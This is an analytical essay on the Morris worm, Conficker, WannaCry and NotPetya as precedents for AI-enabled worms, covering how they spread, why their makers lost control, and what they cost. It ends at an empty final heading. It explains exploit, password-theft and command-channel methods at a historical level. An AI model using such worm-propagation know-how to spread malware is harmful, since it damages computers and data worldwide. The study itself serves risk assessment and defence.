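# NotPetya, WannaCry and earlier worms as precedents for uncontrolled AI malware

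## How worms spread, and how the Morris worm and Conficker escaped control

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next without the attacker breaking into each one. John Brunner described such programs, which he called tapeworms, in his 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. Between 1979 and 1981, researchers at Xerox PARC built harmless ones to do useful work across a network. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, noted that some of these escaped during the tests.

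Worms have escaped their makers' control many times since, long before AI could write or steer them. Uncontrolled spread may have nothing to do with AI, or software that can choose its own attacks may make it worse. Deciding between these possibilities requires knowing how control failed in the earlier cases.

A worm needs a way into each new machine, often an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to take control of a computer. A patch is a software update that removes the flaw, but it protects only the machines whose owners install it. The payload is the part of the malware that does the intended harm, such as encrypting or wiping files. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the research organisation GovAI, uses the terms in much the same way and singles out data-damaging worms, which encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on a large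 number of computers. Most major worms have not been data-damaging. A worm with no payload can still do a lot of harm, because the copying itself uses up processor time and network capacity.

A worm's spread can be uncontrolled in three ways. It can be too fast (faster than the maker expected), too wide (reaching computers the maker did not mean to hit), or beyond recall (the maker has no way to stop it). One can occur without the others. For example, if a vandal wants to hit every computer on earth and releases a worm with no off switch, its spread is beyond recall but not too wide.

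### The Morris worm

The Morris worm, named after Robert Tappan Morris, the Cornell graduate student who released it, began copying itself across the internet on the evening of 2 November 1988. The internet was then the main network of the US research community, with somewhat more than 60,000 computers attached. The worm could infect only Sun 3 and VAX computers running Berkeley versions of the UNIX operating system, but by early morning it had infected a large number of them.

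GAO (1989), the auditing arm of the US Congress, counted four methods the Morris worm used to attack. One abused a debugging feature that many sites had left switched on in the standard mail program. Another used a programming error in a small utility for looking up other users. The worm also guessed passwords, first trying simple variations on the user's own name and then lists of common words. Finally, it exploited the fact that many sites let users move from one computer to another without a password, so a single break-in could open up a local network. A patch could fix the flaws in the mail program and the lookup utility, but not weak passwords or trust between machines, which people relied on for convenience.

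The program had a mechanism for limiting the number of copies. A new copy looked for another copy on the same machine, and if it found one, a random draw decided which would shut down. Spafford, working from reverse-engineered versions of the code, found two weaknesses in this mechanism. First, a new copy had a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check, and a copy that skipped it took no part in later checks either. (Spafford guessed that this rule protected the worm against administrators who might run a decoy to make real copies quit.) Second, a copy that lost the draw kept guessing passwords until it was some way into its word list before quitting.

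A hypothetical example shows why this overloaded machines. Suppose ten copies an hour arrive at one computer. If the check always worked and took effect immediately, the computer would run only one copy. If the losing copies took an hour to quit, about ten copies would be running at any moment, which is a burden but a stable one. Under the one-in-seven rule, the number keeps growing, because an average of 10/7, or about 1.4, of the copies that arrive each hour never quit. There would be ten permanent copies after seven hours and twenty after fourteen, plus the eight or nine that have yet to quit.

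Arrivals would also rise above ten, because every permanent copy causes new infections. If each one caused just one further arrival an hour somewhere on the network, the number of permanent copies would grow by a seventh every hour and double in a little over five hours. After twelve hours, a copy of the real worm also wiped its record of the machines it had already infected, so it could start attacking them again. Spafford reported that some computers were so loaded that they could do no other work, and that some failed completely when they ran out of memory or room for new processes.

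GAO found that the Morris worm had not destroyed or altered files, and that the main harm was lost computing and staff time. But experts told GAO that a few changes to the program would have let it erase files.

Of the three senses, "too fast" seems the best fit. The check suggests that the author wanted to keep the load on each machine low. Spafford, who thought the code mediocre and probably almost untested, suspected that the worm was released prematurely. This is inference from the code and can't settle what the author expected. Nothing in the program as Spafford described it would have let the author call the worm off, and the author couldn't watch it spread either. One routine was supposed to send an occasional signal to a computer at Berkeley, perhaps for monitoring and perhaps to cast suspicion on people there, but a programming mistake kept it from sending anything.

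University programmers ended the outbreak. By 5 a.m. the next day, a group at Berkeley had worked out interim steps to halt the spread, and most sites were clean by Friday evening, two days after the release. Many sites had disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the people sending out the fixes.

Accounts of the Morris worm usually say it infected about 6,000 computers, but that number is very rough, and nobody was responsible for counting. GAO traced it to press reports, which had apparently taken an estimate that a tenth of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were infected and applied that share to the whole network, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who queried users over the internet put the total at between 1,000 and 3,000, so the usual figure could be too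 high by a factor of two to six.

### Conficker

Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, was much more professionally made. It was designed to build a botnet, a network of infected computers that one party can control remotely. The journalist Mark Bowden wrote in *The last word* that its speed of growth was the first thing to surprise Philip Porras, a security researcher who caught it in a decoy computer on 20 November.

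Conficker got in through a flaw in Windows and needed no action by the user. Microsoft had released a patch four weeks before the worm appeared. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security and based on interviews with 15 of the defenders, cites one security firm's estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. A second version, released on 29 December 2008, reached more computers because it could also spread through weak passwords on shared folders and through USB sticks.

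Most sources, including Halstead and Righetti and Scientific American's *What Conficker Reveals about Internet Crime*, estimate that Conficker infected around 10 million machines. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Conficker* (Shin, Gu and colleagues, 2011) cites reports of 7 to 15 million. The Rendon Group found that one company estimated a peak of 15 million, that others thought this too high, and that nearly everyone accepted a figure above 5 million. The estimates are uncertain partly because observers count internet addresses, and many computers can share one address.

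Unlike the Morris worm, Conficker could receive new instructions from its makers. Every day, each infected computer used a formula to generate 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. The makers knew the formula, so they only had to register one of the addresses in advance. But researchers soon worked out the formula too. An informal alliance of software companies, academics and the organisations that run the internet's address system, later known as the Conficker Working Group, began to register or block each day's addresses before the makers could use them.

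The makers responded with a version, first seen in late February 2009, that generated 50,000 addresses a day under more than 100 national and other domains. The defenders had less than three weeks to enlist over 100 countries before it went live on 1 April. Each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000, so if it picked them at random, an address the defenders missed would reach about one infected machine in a hundred that day. The new version also had a peer-to-peer channel, through which infected computers could pass updates to one another without contacting any web address. Some members of the alliance came to think that the 50,000 addresses were a distraction and the peer-to-peer channel was the real threat.

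The blocking mostly worked. The Rendon Group reports that nearly everyone interviewed thought the alliance had kept the makers from gaining control of the botnet, though close to a million machines received the upgraded version. The cleanup failed, and millions of computers kept the earlier versions. Microsoft later described the fight as a partial win for the attackers, because the infected machines were still open to remote control. Ten years after the outbreak, as many as 500,000 unpatched computers may still have carried the worm.

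Recall was a more complicated matter with Conficker than it had been in 1988, because the makers could withdraw at least some of what they had sent out. In April 2009 they used the upgraded machines to install a spam program and fake antivirus software. This last version of the worm deleted itself on 3 May, as programmed, although the *Conficker Summary and Review* from ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, notes that it left the peer-to-peer network in place. On machines with the earlier versions, the alliance had cut the channel through which the makers might have sent an order to stop, but the worm did not need that channel to copy itself. It kept looking for new computers, and nobody could switch it off everywhere, partly because the defenders had succeeded in cutting the channel.

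The first version of Conficker also included an early attempt at selective targeting. It checked for a Ukrainian keyboard layout and left computers that had one alone. Some analysts concluded that the author had ties to Ukraine and wanted to avoid breaking local law. The check was crude because it did not spare computers in Ukraine that used a different layout. The makers dropped it in the second version, five weeks later. Because they removed the limit themselves, Conficker is not an example of careful targeting that failed.

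The best-known explanation for why such a large botnet did so little is that it spread too successfully. Bekker (2019), in *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned*, summarises a later article by Bowden, who drew on a 2015 paper in a little-read US government journal. According to this account, the makers were Ukrainian criminals building a platform for theft. The worm spread further than they had expected or wanted, and experts all over the world were watching it, so it became "too hot to use". If that is right, Conficker was too fast in the sense defined above, and its speed ruined its makers' plan to profit from it.

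The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Halstead and Righetti repeat it, but they cite Bowden, so they add no independent support. Bowden acknowledged that some experts disagree about who made the worm. Rodney Joffe, a technologist at the network company Neustar, had already dismissed a similar theory in The Register (2010), that Conficker was a criminals' experiment that proved too successful to be useful. The Rendon Group lists rival ideas, including that the worm was a decoy, that its makers were waiting for a buyer, or that a state was behind it. It also observes that the author did not seem to have tried very hard to beat the blocking. That fits the decoy theory about as well as it fits an author who had been scared off.

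### The wider record

Famous cases like the Morris worm and Conficker can mislead readers about how common major worms are. The best available list is researcher Tom Johansmeyer's dataset, which covers 1998 to 2023. It includes attacks that hit a significant number of companies and caused more than $800 million in damage according to at least one public source. Halstead and Righetti count 17 worms in the dataset. Thirteen date from before 2005, including five from 2003. Only four of the 17 damaged data. These were ILOVEYOU in 2000, SirCam in 2001, and WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017.

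The damage figures behind the list are poor, which makes both the number of worms on it and their costs unreliable. Halstead and Righetti say they found no reason to think that the exaggeration changed over time. Yet in their appendix they trace many of the largest early figures to a single security firm with a reputation for inflating them, which could have lifted some early worms over the $800 million threshold. They call the dataset weak evidence of a decline. Infection counts from other sources show that many of the early worms did reach a very large number of machines (about 50 million for ILOVEYOU, about 7 million for Klez in 2001).

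Better defenses are a good explanation for why worms became harder to launch. Nine of the thirteen early worms spread by email and needed someone to open an attachment or click a link. In 2003 Microsoft introduced a filter that by the following year stopped over 90% of unwanted mail. It also began regular patching in 2003, explicitly in response to worms, and in 2004 it made updates the default in Windows XP, which raised the share of users who were up to date from 5% to 90%. As a result, worms took more work to build. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate of two person-weeks for ILOVEYOU and put WannaCry and NotPetya at a person-year or more of work at state-level skill.

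Patching has limits, since Conficker spread widely after a patch was out. In 2003, SQL Slammer exploited a flaw that had had a patch for six months, and it still reached 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Criminals' motives may also have changed. If Conficker's makers found their worm too conspicuous to use, other criminals had a reason to prefer quieter methods, regardless of their skills.

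Filters do little against a worm that spreads without help from users. Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploit" for one that needs no user action, runs the attacker's code with high privileges and works on more than 10 million systems. By their count, five of the 17 worms had one. Conficker was the third, followed by WannaCry and NotPetya, which both relied on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and that leaked to the public in April 2017.

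## How WannaCry and NotPetya spread, and where control failed

The best known of the leaked exploits is EternalBlue, which attacks a flaw in an old Windows protocol for sharing files between computers. The NSA had it by 2012 at the latest and used it in secret for at least five years, for surveillance and counterterrorism. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it along with other NSA tools, and in early 2017 the agency told Microsoft which flaws the thieves could exploit. The rest took less than four months:

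- 14 March 2017: Microsoft released a patch.
- 14 April: the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.
- 12 May: WannaCry appeared, 28 days after the leak.
- 27 June: NotPetya struck, 74 days after the leak.

Users therefore had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. As with Conficker, many had not done so.

EternalBlue was an elite exploit unusually well suited to a worm. Halstead and Righetti point out that it needed no password, and that many vulnerable computers accepted file-sharing connections from the open internet, so any infected machine in the world could reach them. It gained the highest privileges Windows has, which gave the payload access to backups and system files as well as documents. About 400 million computers were vulnerable before the patch.

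### WannaCry

WannaCry searched for vulnerable machines on the local network and at random addresses on the internet. When it found one, it broke in with EternalBlue and installed a second leaked NSA tool as a back door. It used the back door to install ransomware, which encrypted the user's files and demanded payment. The infected machine then began searching too. Halstead and Righetti put the total at about 230,000 infections in around seven hours, and cite an estimate that the number was doubling every 1.2 hours, a rate that would have multiplied it by ten in another four hours.

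A kill switch, a condition built into malware that stops it when met, ended WannaCry's growth. The worm checked whether a certain gibberish web address led to a live page, and if it did, the worm did not encrypt the machine's files. No such page existed until a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, found the address in the code and registered it for a small fee. This greatly slowed the damage, but some infected machines could not reach the address, for example because a firewall blocked it, and WannaCry still encrypted their files.

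It is hard to say in what sense WannaCry was out of control. The worm picked its victims at random, so it had no intended targets to spread beyond, although North Korea, whose hackers the United States has charged with making it, presumably did not want to hit its ally China. Its makers could have activated its kill switch by registering the address as easily as Hutchins did, but they had lost exclusive control of the switch because anyone who read the code could use it.

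Nobody outside the group knows why the switch was there. The makers may have wanted some control over the spread. Hutchins has suggested, based on the many flaws in the code, that WannaCry got out by accident, slightly earlier than planned. For instance, the makers had no way to match a ransom payment to a particular computer, and few victims paid. This is conjecture, and careless programmers working to schedule could have left the same flaws. An accidental release would also fit with the spreading part being new, since researchers had found a test version in February 2017 that could not yet spread. If Hutchins is right, the makers lost control before the worm had copied itself, and better targeting would not have helped them.

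### NotPetya

Sandworm, the group behind NotPetya, gained access differently. The United States has charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia denies responsibility, and a Kremlin spokesman rejected the accusation "categorically" (Fortune, 2018).

Sandworm broke into the server that distributed updates for M.E.Doc, a tax and accounting program that about 80% of Ukrainian firms used. *The MeDoc Connection*, an investigation by Cisco Talos, found that the attackers had used stolen credentials to make the update server forward connections to their own machine. Customers' computers then downloaded the malware as if it were a routine update.

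From there NotPetya spread through each company's internal network. It used EternalBlue and a related NSA exploit, EternalRomance, against machines without the patch. To reach patched machines, it stole passwords with a version of Mimikatz, a free tool that the French researcher Benjamin Delpy released in 2011 to show that Windows left users' passwords in a computer's memory. The patch didn't block logins with a valid password. If a company had patched every machine but one, and an administrator had logged in to that one, NotPetya could break into it, read the administrator's password and log in to all the other machines the administrator had access to.

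NotPetya spread extremely fast inside a network. The fullest account is Andy Greenberg's WIRED article *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018). He reports that NotPetya brought down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds and fully infected part of a transport hub in 16 seconds. It also locked about 90% of the computers at another bank, Oschadbank. Nobody can respond in 45 seconds, so for most victims the outbreak was over before they knew about it.

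Infected machines displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin, but this was a disguise. NotPetya had scrambled the part of the disk that tells a computer where to find its operating system, and no key existed to reverse it. The attackers could not have undone the damage even if they had wanted to. Within a week, the Slovak security firm ESET concluded in *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017) that the attackers meant to cause damage and had done all they could to make recovery very unlikely.

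### From one computer in Odessa to the whole of Maersk

Maersk, the Danish company that then accounted for close to a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, had an office in the Ukrainian port of Odessa. A finance executive there had asked the IT staff to install M.E.Doc on a single computer, which, according to WIRED, was enough to let NotPetya into the company's network.

On the afternoon of 27 June, screens went black across Maersk's Copenhagen headquarters. Employees ran through the building telling colleagues to unplug their machines, and the IT staff needed more than two hours to disconnect the global network. By then the infection had stopped work at 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals, from Los Angeles to Mumbai. NotPetya wiped the terminal software that read the ships' cargo lists, though it did not infect the ships' own computers. Port staff therefore could not tell what was in the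 containers. At Elizabeth, New Jersey, hundreds of trucks queued for miles because the terminal gate could not check them in. The drivers had no connection to Ukraine or M.E.Doc, and most did not work for Maersk.

Maersk sent hundreds of people to an office in Maidenhead, west of London, to rebuild the network. They found backups of nearly all the individual servers, but none of the domain controllers, the servers that hold a map of the network and decide which users may use which systems. Maersk had about 150 domain controllers that synchronized their data, and had relied on them to back one another up. This works well if a few fail, but not against a worm that can reach all of them at once through the same connections that synchronize them.

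One of Maersk's domain controllers had survived NotPetya, in Ghana, because a power cut had knocked it offline before the attack. The office's internet connection was so slow that sending the data to England would have taken days, and nobody on the staff had a British visa. So a Ghanaian employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague at the airport, who took it to London. Maersk's chairman later said the company had rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, though some staff worked day and night for nearly two months. He put the cost at up to $300 million.

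In 2016, some of Maersk's IT executives warned that its network had too few internal barriers and that malware in one part could spread to the rest. The company approved and budgeted for a redesign but never carried it out, and senior managers' bonuses did not depend on its completion. Maersk was therefore partly responsible for how far NotPetya spread through its network. Sandworm had no obvious way to know in advance how its foreign victims' networks were laid out.

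### Was NotPetya limited or reckless?

Greenberg later wrote a book about the group, *Sandworm* (2019). *When cyberwar struck its first civilian target*, Nussbaum's review of the book, describes the attack as the first worldwide epidemic of data destruction. Greenberg presents NotPetya as a weapon that a state used against one country, but its effects spread far beyond that country and even reached the attacker's own side. In an interview with Rhysider, host of the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, Greenberg listed the oil company Rosneft, the steelmaker Evraz and the medical firm Invitro among the Russian victims. The White House called NotPetya "reckless and indiscriminate" in a statement of 15 February 2018.

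Halstead and Righetti describe NotPetya as designed to confine its damage to Ukraine. Their main evidence is that it spread only within networks, even though it carried the exploit that had let WannaCry spread between strangers' computers across the internet. A simple change would have removed this limit. NotPetya hit organisations that used M.E.Doc or shared a network with someone who did, and about 75% of infections were in Ukraine.

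These descriptions are compatible because they apply to different stages of the attack. The design restricted where NotPetya could start, although having M.E.Doc indicated only that a firm paid taxes in Ukraine, not that it was located there. None of these accounts mentions anything that restricted where NotPetya went next, such as a check on a computer's location or owner. Conficker's first version had at least checked the keyboard layout. "Indiscriminate" is therefore an accurate description of what NotPetya did inside networks, but not of how those networks were selected.

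Calling NotPetya "reckless" is a claim about what its makers could have foreseen, and the evidence for it is fairly strong. It was public knowledge that multinational companies had offices in Ukraine and needed Ukrainian tax software. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), based partly on interviews in Ukraine, also reports that in May Sandworm sent a less harmful program, XData, through the same update server, infecting 134 victims. One count posted publicly at the time put 91% of them in Ukraine and a few per cent in Russia. Nobody can show that Sandworm read this count, but it had more than five weeks before NotPetya to notice that M.E.Doc's customers were not all in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti class the harm to Russian companies as unforeseen, which may be true, but Sandworm could have foreseen it.

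It is unclear whether NotPetya's makers minded that it spread outside Ukraine. Craig Williams of Cisco Talos told WIRED that the foreign damage was deliberate, a warning to anyone who did business in Ukraine. The Russian victims are evidence against this, since Russia had little reason to warn a company like Rosneft, though Sandworm might have accepted them as collateral damage. Staff at the Ukrainian security firm ISSP think that NotPetya was also meant to wipe traces of earlier spying. That would explain why the destruction was so thorough, but it gives little indication of how far the malware was supposed to spread.

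ESET's reading was the opposite of Williams's. Reuters' *Ukraine points finger at Russian security services in recent cyber attack* (2017) quoted ESET's view that the attackers had aimed at businesses in Ukraine but "apparently underestimated" how well the malware could spread, and lost control of it. If so, NotPetya spread both too fast and too widely. This reading is more common and probably better, but it has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Maschmeyer says that forensic evidence shows a loss of control, but he cites the same ESET analysis, and ESET inferred the attackers' expectations from the outcome.

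Maschmeyer explains why control failed by arguing that covert cyber operations face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, in which a gain in one tends to mean a loss in the others. Speed here means the time from starting an operation to seeing its effects, not how fast a worm copies itself. Intensity covers how badly the operation hurts each target and how many targets it hurts. Control covers both the systems the attacker has entered and the effects produced through them.

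NotPetya took about six months to prepare, compared with 31 months for Sandworm's 2016 attack on Kyiv's power grid, and a single anonymous expert estimated that it disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine alone. The worm spread automatically, so Sandworm didn't have to study each victim, but it would have needed to do so to predict where the worm would go. The group would have had to map the networks of M.E.Doc's customers, machine by machine, including their links abroad. Maschmeyer thinks it exceedingly unlikely that Sandworm could have done this in the few weeks it had.

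He offers BadRabbit, which Sandworm released in October 2017, as a further test. It shared much of NotPetya's code, but its encryption was reversible, and it spread through fake software updates that users had to click on. It took about a year to develop and hit only around 200 targets. As the theory predicts, more control came with less speed and intensity.

BadRabbit fits the theory less neatly than it first appears. About 65% of its victims were in Russia, a far larger share than NotPetya's, which is strange if it was the better controlled of two Russian weapons. Maschmeyer also dates the start of work on BadRabbit to around September 2016, before work on NotPetya began, so the extra months can't all have gone into correcting NotPetya's mistakes. And a handful of operations by one group is a small sample for a general law. Healey (2022) criticised the theory's wider conclusion, that cyber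 operations are of limited use to states, for ignoring several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that such operations become less effective the more important and urgent the goal. Whoever is right, an attacker whose worm spreads automatically can control where it goes only by limiting it in advance or by learning about the target networks.

### Were exploits the scarce ingredient?

Halstead and Righetti infer that if many people would like to release a destructive worm, the main obstacle is a shortage of elite exploits, more than a lack of any other skill needed to write one. WannaCry and NotPetya are the only major worms since 2009 in the dataset they use, and both appeared within eleven weeks of the EternalBlue leak. WannaCry is the clearer case because its makers had working ransomware by February 2017 but no way to spread it, and they released a worm four weeks after the leak.

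A third worm, EternalRocks, also appeared about a month after the leak. It used seven of the leaked NSA tools, while WannaCry used two, and some observers thought it was more complex than WannaCry. It had no destructive payload, and its developer shut it down within weeks after the press took notice. However, Halstead and Righetti cite a price of around $1,000 for ready-made payloads comparable to those WannaCry and NotPetya used, so someone able to build EternalRocks could probably have made it destructive.

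NotPetya supports the inference less than its date suggests. There are signs that its makers had the NSA exploits by February, two months before the public leak. It also got into companies through a hijacked software update and moved between patched machines with stolen passwords, neither of which required an elite exploit. EternalBlue surely made the attack worse, but nobody has shown how much of the damage NotPetya would have done without it. Russia could probably also have developed its own exploit. Halstead and Righetti allow for this, and suggest that the leak may have mattered to Russia because it could then use a valuable kind of exploit in a worm without giving up a secret one.

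The main evidence against the inference is that no lone hacker is known to have built a comparable worm from the same leak. EternalBlue was free to anyone, and Halstead and Righetti think it 99% likely that, in a given year, at least one hobbyist would release a data-damaging worm if able to. Yet the two worms that did the damage came from states, and even North Korea's was full of errors. Halstead and Righetti's own estimates, and the median estimates of the people they surveyed, gave individual hackers who already had an elite exploit only a 0.1% to 10% chance of being able to build a data-damaging worm with it.

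EternalBlue probably took more labour than the rest of WannaCry, but the estimates overlap. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on the exploit, or 12 to 60 person-months if one to five people worked on it, as Halstead and Righetti assume. Their estimate for building the rest of WannaCry, also based on guesses about the size of the team, is 3 to 25 person-months.

The shortage of exploits therefore seems to be the tightest constraint on would-be attackers, though a second constraint is nearly as tight. The absence of lone hackers is weaker evidence than it first appears. Nobody knows who wrote EternalRocks, and it may have been one person. The leak also came a month after the patch, so the number of vulnerable machines was already falling. An amateur who needed half a year to write a worm around EternalBlue would have finished after most of its targets were no longer vulnerable.

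## What the outbreaks cost, and how far to trust the $10 billion figure

Most accounts put NotPetya's total damage at $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti traced the number to Greenberg's 2018 WIRED article, in which Tom Bossert confirmed a White House assessment that the attack had cost at least that much. Bossert was the Trump administration's most senior cybersecurity official when NotPetya struck, so he presumably knew what the government believed. But no calculation behind the assessment is public, and outsiders cannot tell which countries or kinds of loss it covers.

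The $10 billion figure is repeated so often that it looks better supported than it is. In February 2018 the White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history", but the statement quoted in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’* (Meyer, 2018) gave no dollar amount. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a case study of the attack on Maersk, gives $10 billion as an estimate without its own calculation. Testing the figure requires going back to the losses that victims reported.

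### What companies reported

*Pirates without Borders*, a 2020 Federal Reserve paper by Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, collects the losses of eight listed companies from regulatory filings and press reports. A journal published the paper in 2023.

| Company | Reported loss | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $670 million | Lost sales, manufacturing and repair costs in 2017 |
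| FedEx (delivery) | $400 million | Lost revenue and repairs at TNT Express, its European business |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | Lost revenue, repairs and extraordinary costs |
| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | $84 million for investigation and repairs, the rest lost sales |
| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117 million | Halted production, shipping and invoicing |
| Nuance (dictation software) | $92 million | $68 million in lost revenue, $24 million in repairs |
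| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | Mostly delayed sales |
| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | Costs before insurance |

The losses add up to about $1.8 billion. This is the best documented part of NotPetya's cost, but the entries measure different things. Some count lost revenue, which overstates a company's loss because a company that sells less usually spends less too. Beiersdorf's entry seems to be little more than the €35 million of sales that were delayed from the second quarter of 2017 to the third, which is hardly a loss.

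Estimates of Maersk's losses are fairly consistent. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware* gives a range of 1.3 to 1.9 billion Danish kroner, very roughly $200 million to $300 million. According to Idaho National Laboratory, Maersk's former technology chief said in 2019 that the attack cost $350 million, of which only $30 million was for recovery. On his figures, more than 90% of the cost was for something other than recovery, even though Maersk's shipping volume fell by only 20% because staff handled the rest by hand.

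Figures for Merck's losses differ by a factor of two. The company said NotPetya had caused more than $1.4 billion in losses, according to the ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*. The $670 million figure covered only 2017, and Merck had an incentive to count every loss its insurance might cover, which may explain the gap. Using the larger figure would bring the eight companies' total losses to about $2.5 billion.

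### Merck's insurance case

Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies, which together covered up to $1.75 billion in losses above a $150 million deductible. The policies expressly covered the destruction of computer data but excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. The insurers' consultants had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind NotPetya, and most of the insurers refused to pay. Merck sued in August 2018. Covington (2023), the law firm that represented Merck, counted more than 30 insurers opposing it.

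A trial court sided with Merck in December 2021, noting that the insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming more common but had not changed the exclusion's wording. Many insurers settled, but eight appealed, with $699 million still in dispute. They argued that "hostile" covered any government action that reflected ill will.

The Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court rejected this on 1 May 2023 in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company*. The judges held that the exclusion required military action, and so did not apply to an attack on an accounting-software company and its civilian customers, whether or not a government was responsible. They found that courts had previously applied such exclusions only where there was a clear war or concerted military action. One court had applied an exclusion to a milk plant near Saigon that burned down after an aircraft dropped a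 flare during the Vietnam War, while another had refused to apply one to an airliner that hijackers destroyed. The judges declined to say which cyberattacks, if any, the exclusion would cover.

New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to hear the case but never ruled. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reported that Merck and the remaining insurers settled on 3 January 2024, shortly before oral argument. The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024).

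The appeal was about who had to pay, so it doesn't help check the $1.4 billion figure. Insurance doesn't change the total damage, because a payout only moves the loss from Merck to its insurers.

### The one study with a published method

The eight companies' losses add up to far less than $10 billion. Most of the rest would have to come from smaller victims, from Ukraine, or from people and firms that NotPetya didn't infect but that depended on an infected organization.

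Crosignani and colleagues estimated what the eight companies' customers lost. They identified 233 customers from a database of supply-chain relationships and compared the change in their profits after the attack with the change at firms of similar size in the same industry and country. They give the example of two American medical equipment makers, one that ships with Maersk and one that ships with Evergreen. Maersk had a subsidiary in Ukraine and Evergreen did not, which has nothing to do with how well either manufacturer is run. If the Maersk customer's profits fall relative to the Evergreen customer's, NotPetya is a likely cause.

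Crosignani and colleagues found that the customers' annual profits fell by 1.3 percentage points of total assets relative to the comparison firms, or about a quarter of a typical firm's profit. The drop was concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers, as one would expect if missing deliveries caused it. The eight companies' own suppliers showed no clear loss. They conservatively estimate that the customers lost $7.3 billion in profits, which brings the total to $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars. Halstead and Righetti convert this to about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars.

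This supports Bossert's figure, since the method doesn't use it. But the two numbers are close partly by luck, because the $7.3 billion estimate is very imprecise. The standard error on the 1.3 points is 0.6 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.5 points. If the dollar loss scales in proportion, the customers could have lost anywhere from under $1 billion to about $14 billion.

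The conversion from percentage points to dollars is also uncertain. The 1.3 points are an average that counts small and large customers equally. The study's summary statistics suggest the customers had about $9 trillion in total assets, so applying the average to all of them would give a loss of more than $100 billion a year. This is hard to believe of an attack that cost the eight companies themselves around $2 billion. The $7.3 billion must therefore have been calculated from a much smaller base, and a different choice of base could change it a lot.

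The study also omits many victims. It excludes firms in Ukraine and Russia, which is a large omission because about three quarters of infections were in Ukraine. It leaves out organisations with no public accounts, such as government agencies and hospitals. Two large foreign victims, Saint-Gobain and the law firm DLA Piper, are missing because the database lacked the necessary information on their customers and suppliers.

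Other features push the estimate up. Some sales were only delayed, and others went to rivals. Suppose a firm that ships with Maersk loses $10 million in profit because its goods are stuck, and a firm that ships with Evergreen picks up the orders and earns $10 million more. The world has lost nothing, but the gap between the two firms' profits has widened by $20 million. In practice the gain would be spread over many firms, not all of them in the comparison group, so the distortion would be smaller. Halstead and Righetti doubt that such offsets cancel the whole loss, but say their size is hard to know.

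Halstead and Righetti tried to correct for the missing Ukrainian victims. They used Ukraine's share of infections and its lower incomes to estimate a worldwide cost of about $17 billion. Their correction adds several billion dollars, which is hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, or about $560 million.

Halstead and Righetti also built an estimate from the minister's claim, which implies a cost of about $1,100 per infection if NotPetya infected 500,000 computers in Ukraine. They scaled this up for richer countries in proportion to GDP per person (by 17 for Germany, for example) and got a worldwide total of $2.6 billion. Both inputs are weak. The infection count comes from the single anonymous expert Maschmeyer interviewed, and the head of Ukraine's cyber police called the damage calculations "rather arbitrary" in the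 same article that quoted the minister. Halstead and Righetti give this method less weight and settle on damage of around $10 billion.

A dollar total also understates how much of the harm fell on Ukraine. Ukrainians were much poorer than people in most other affected countries, so losing the same sum hurt them more.

### WannaCry

The evidence on WannaCry's cost is weaker. Halstead and Righetti found no systematic estimate of the total, so they made two of their own, which gave a range of $1 billion to $4 billion.

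They calculated the top of the range by multiplying WannaCry's 230,000 infections by NotPetya's cost per infection, which they estimated at about $17,000. They treat this as an upper bound because WannaCry did less damage to each machine and victims could sometimes recover their files. But the $17,000 depends on the NotPetya total and on the same anonymous expert's count, so an error in either would also affect the upper bound.

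The bottom of the range is extrapolated from WannaCry's cost to England's National Health Service (NHS). Ghafur and colleagues (2019) estimated that the attack cost NHS hospitals about £6 million. Halstead and Righetti scaled this up to the whole health service and then to the world, and reached about $1 billion, though they say they have little confidence in the result. The UK health department estimated the NHS's costs at £92 million, about 15 times higher. In a footnote, Halstead and Righetti show that if WannaCry's cost as a share of world output had matched its cost as a share of the NHS budget, the total would be between $4.4 billion and $68 billion, depending on which NHS figure one uses. Even $4.4 billion is above their upper bound.

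Press reports have also put WannaCry's cost at $4 billion or $8 billion. Both figures come from one insurance analytics company, Cyence, and Halstead and Righetti could not find its calculations. WannaCry probably cost billions of dollars, but it's hard to be more precise.

### If WannaCry had kept spreading

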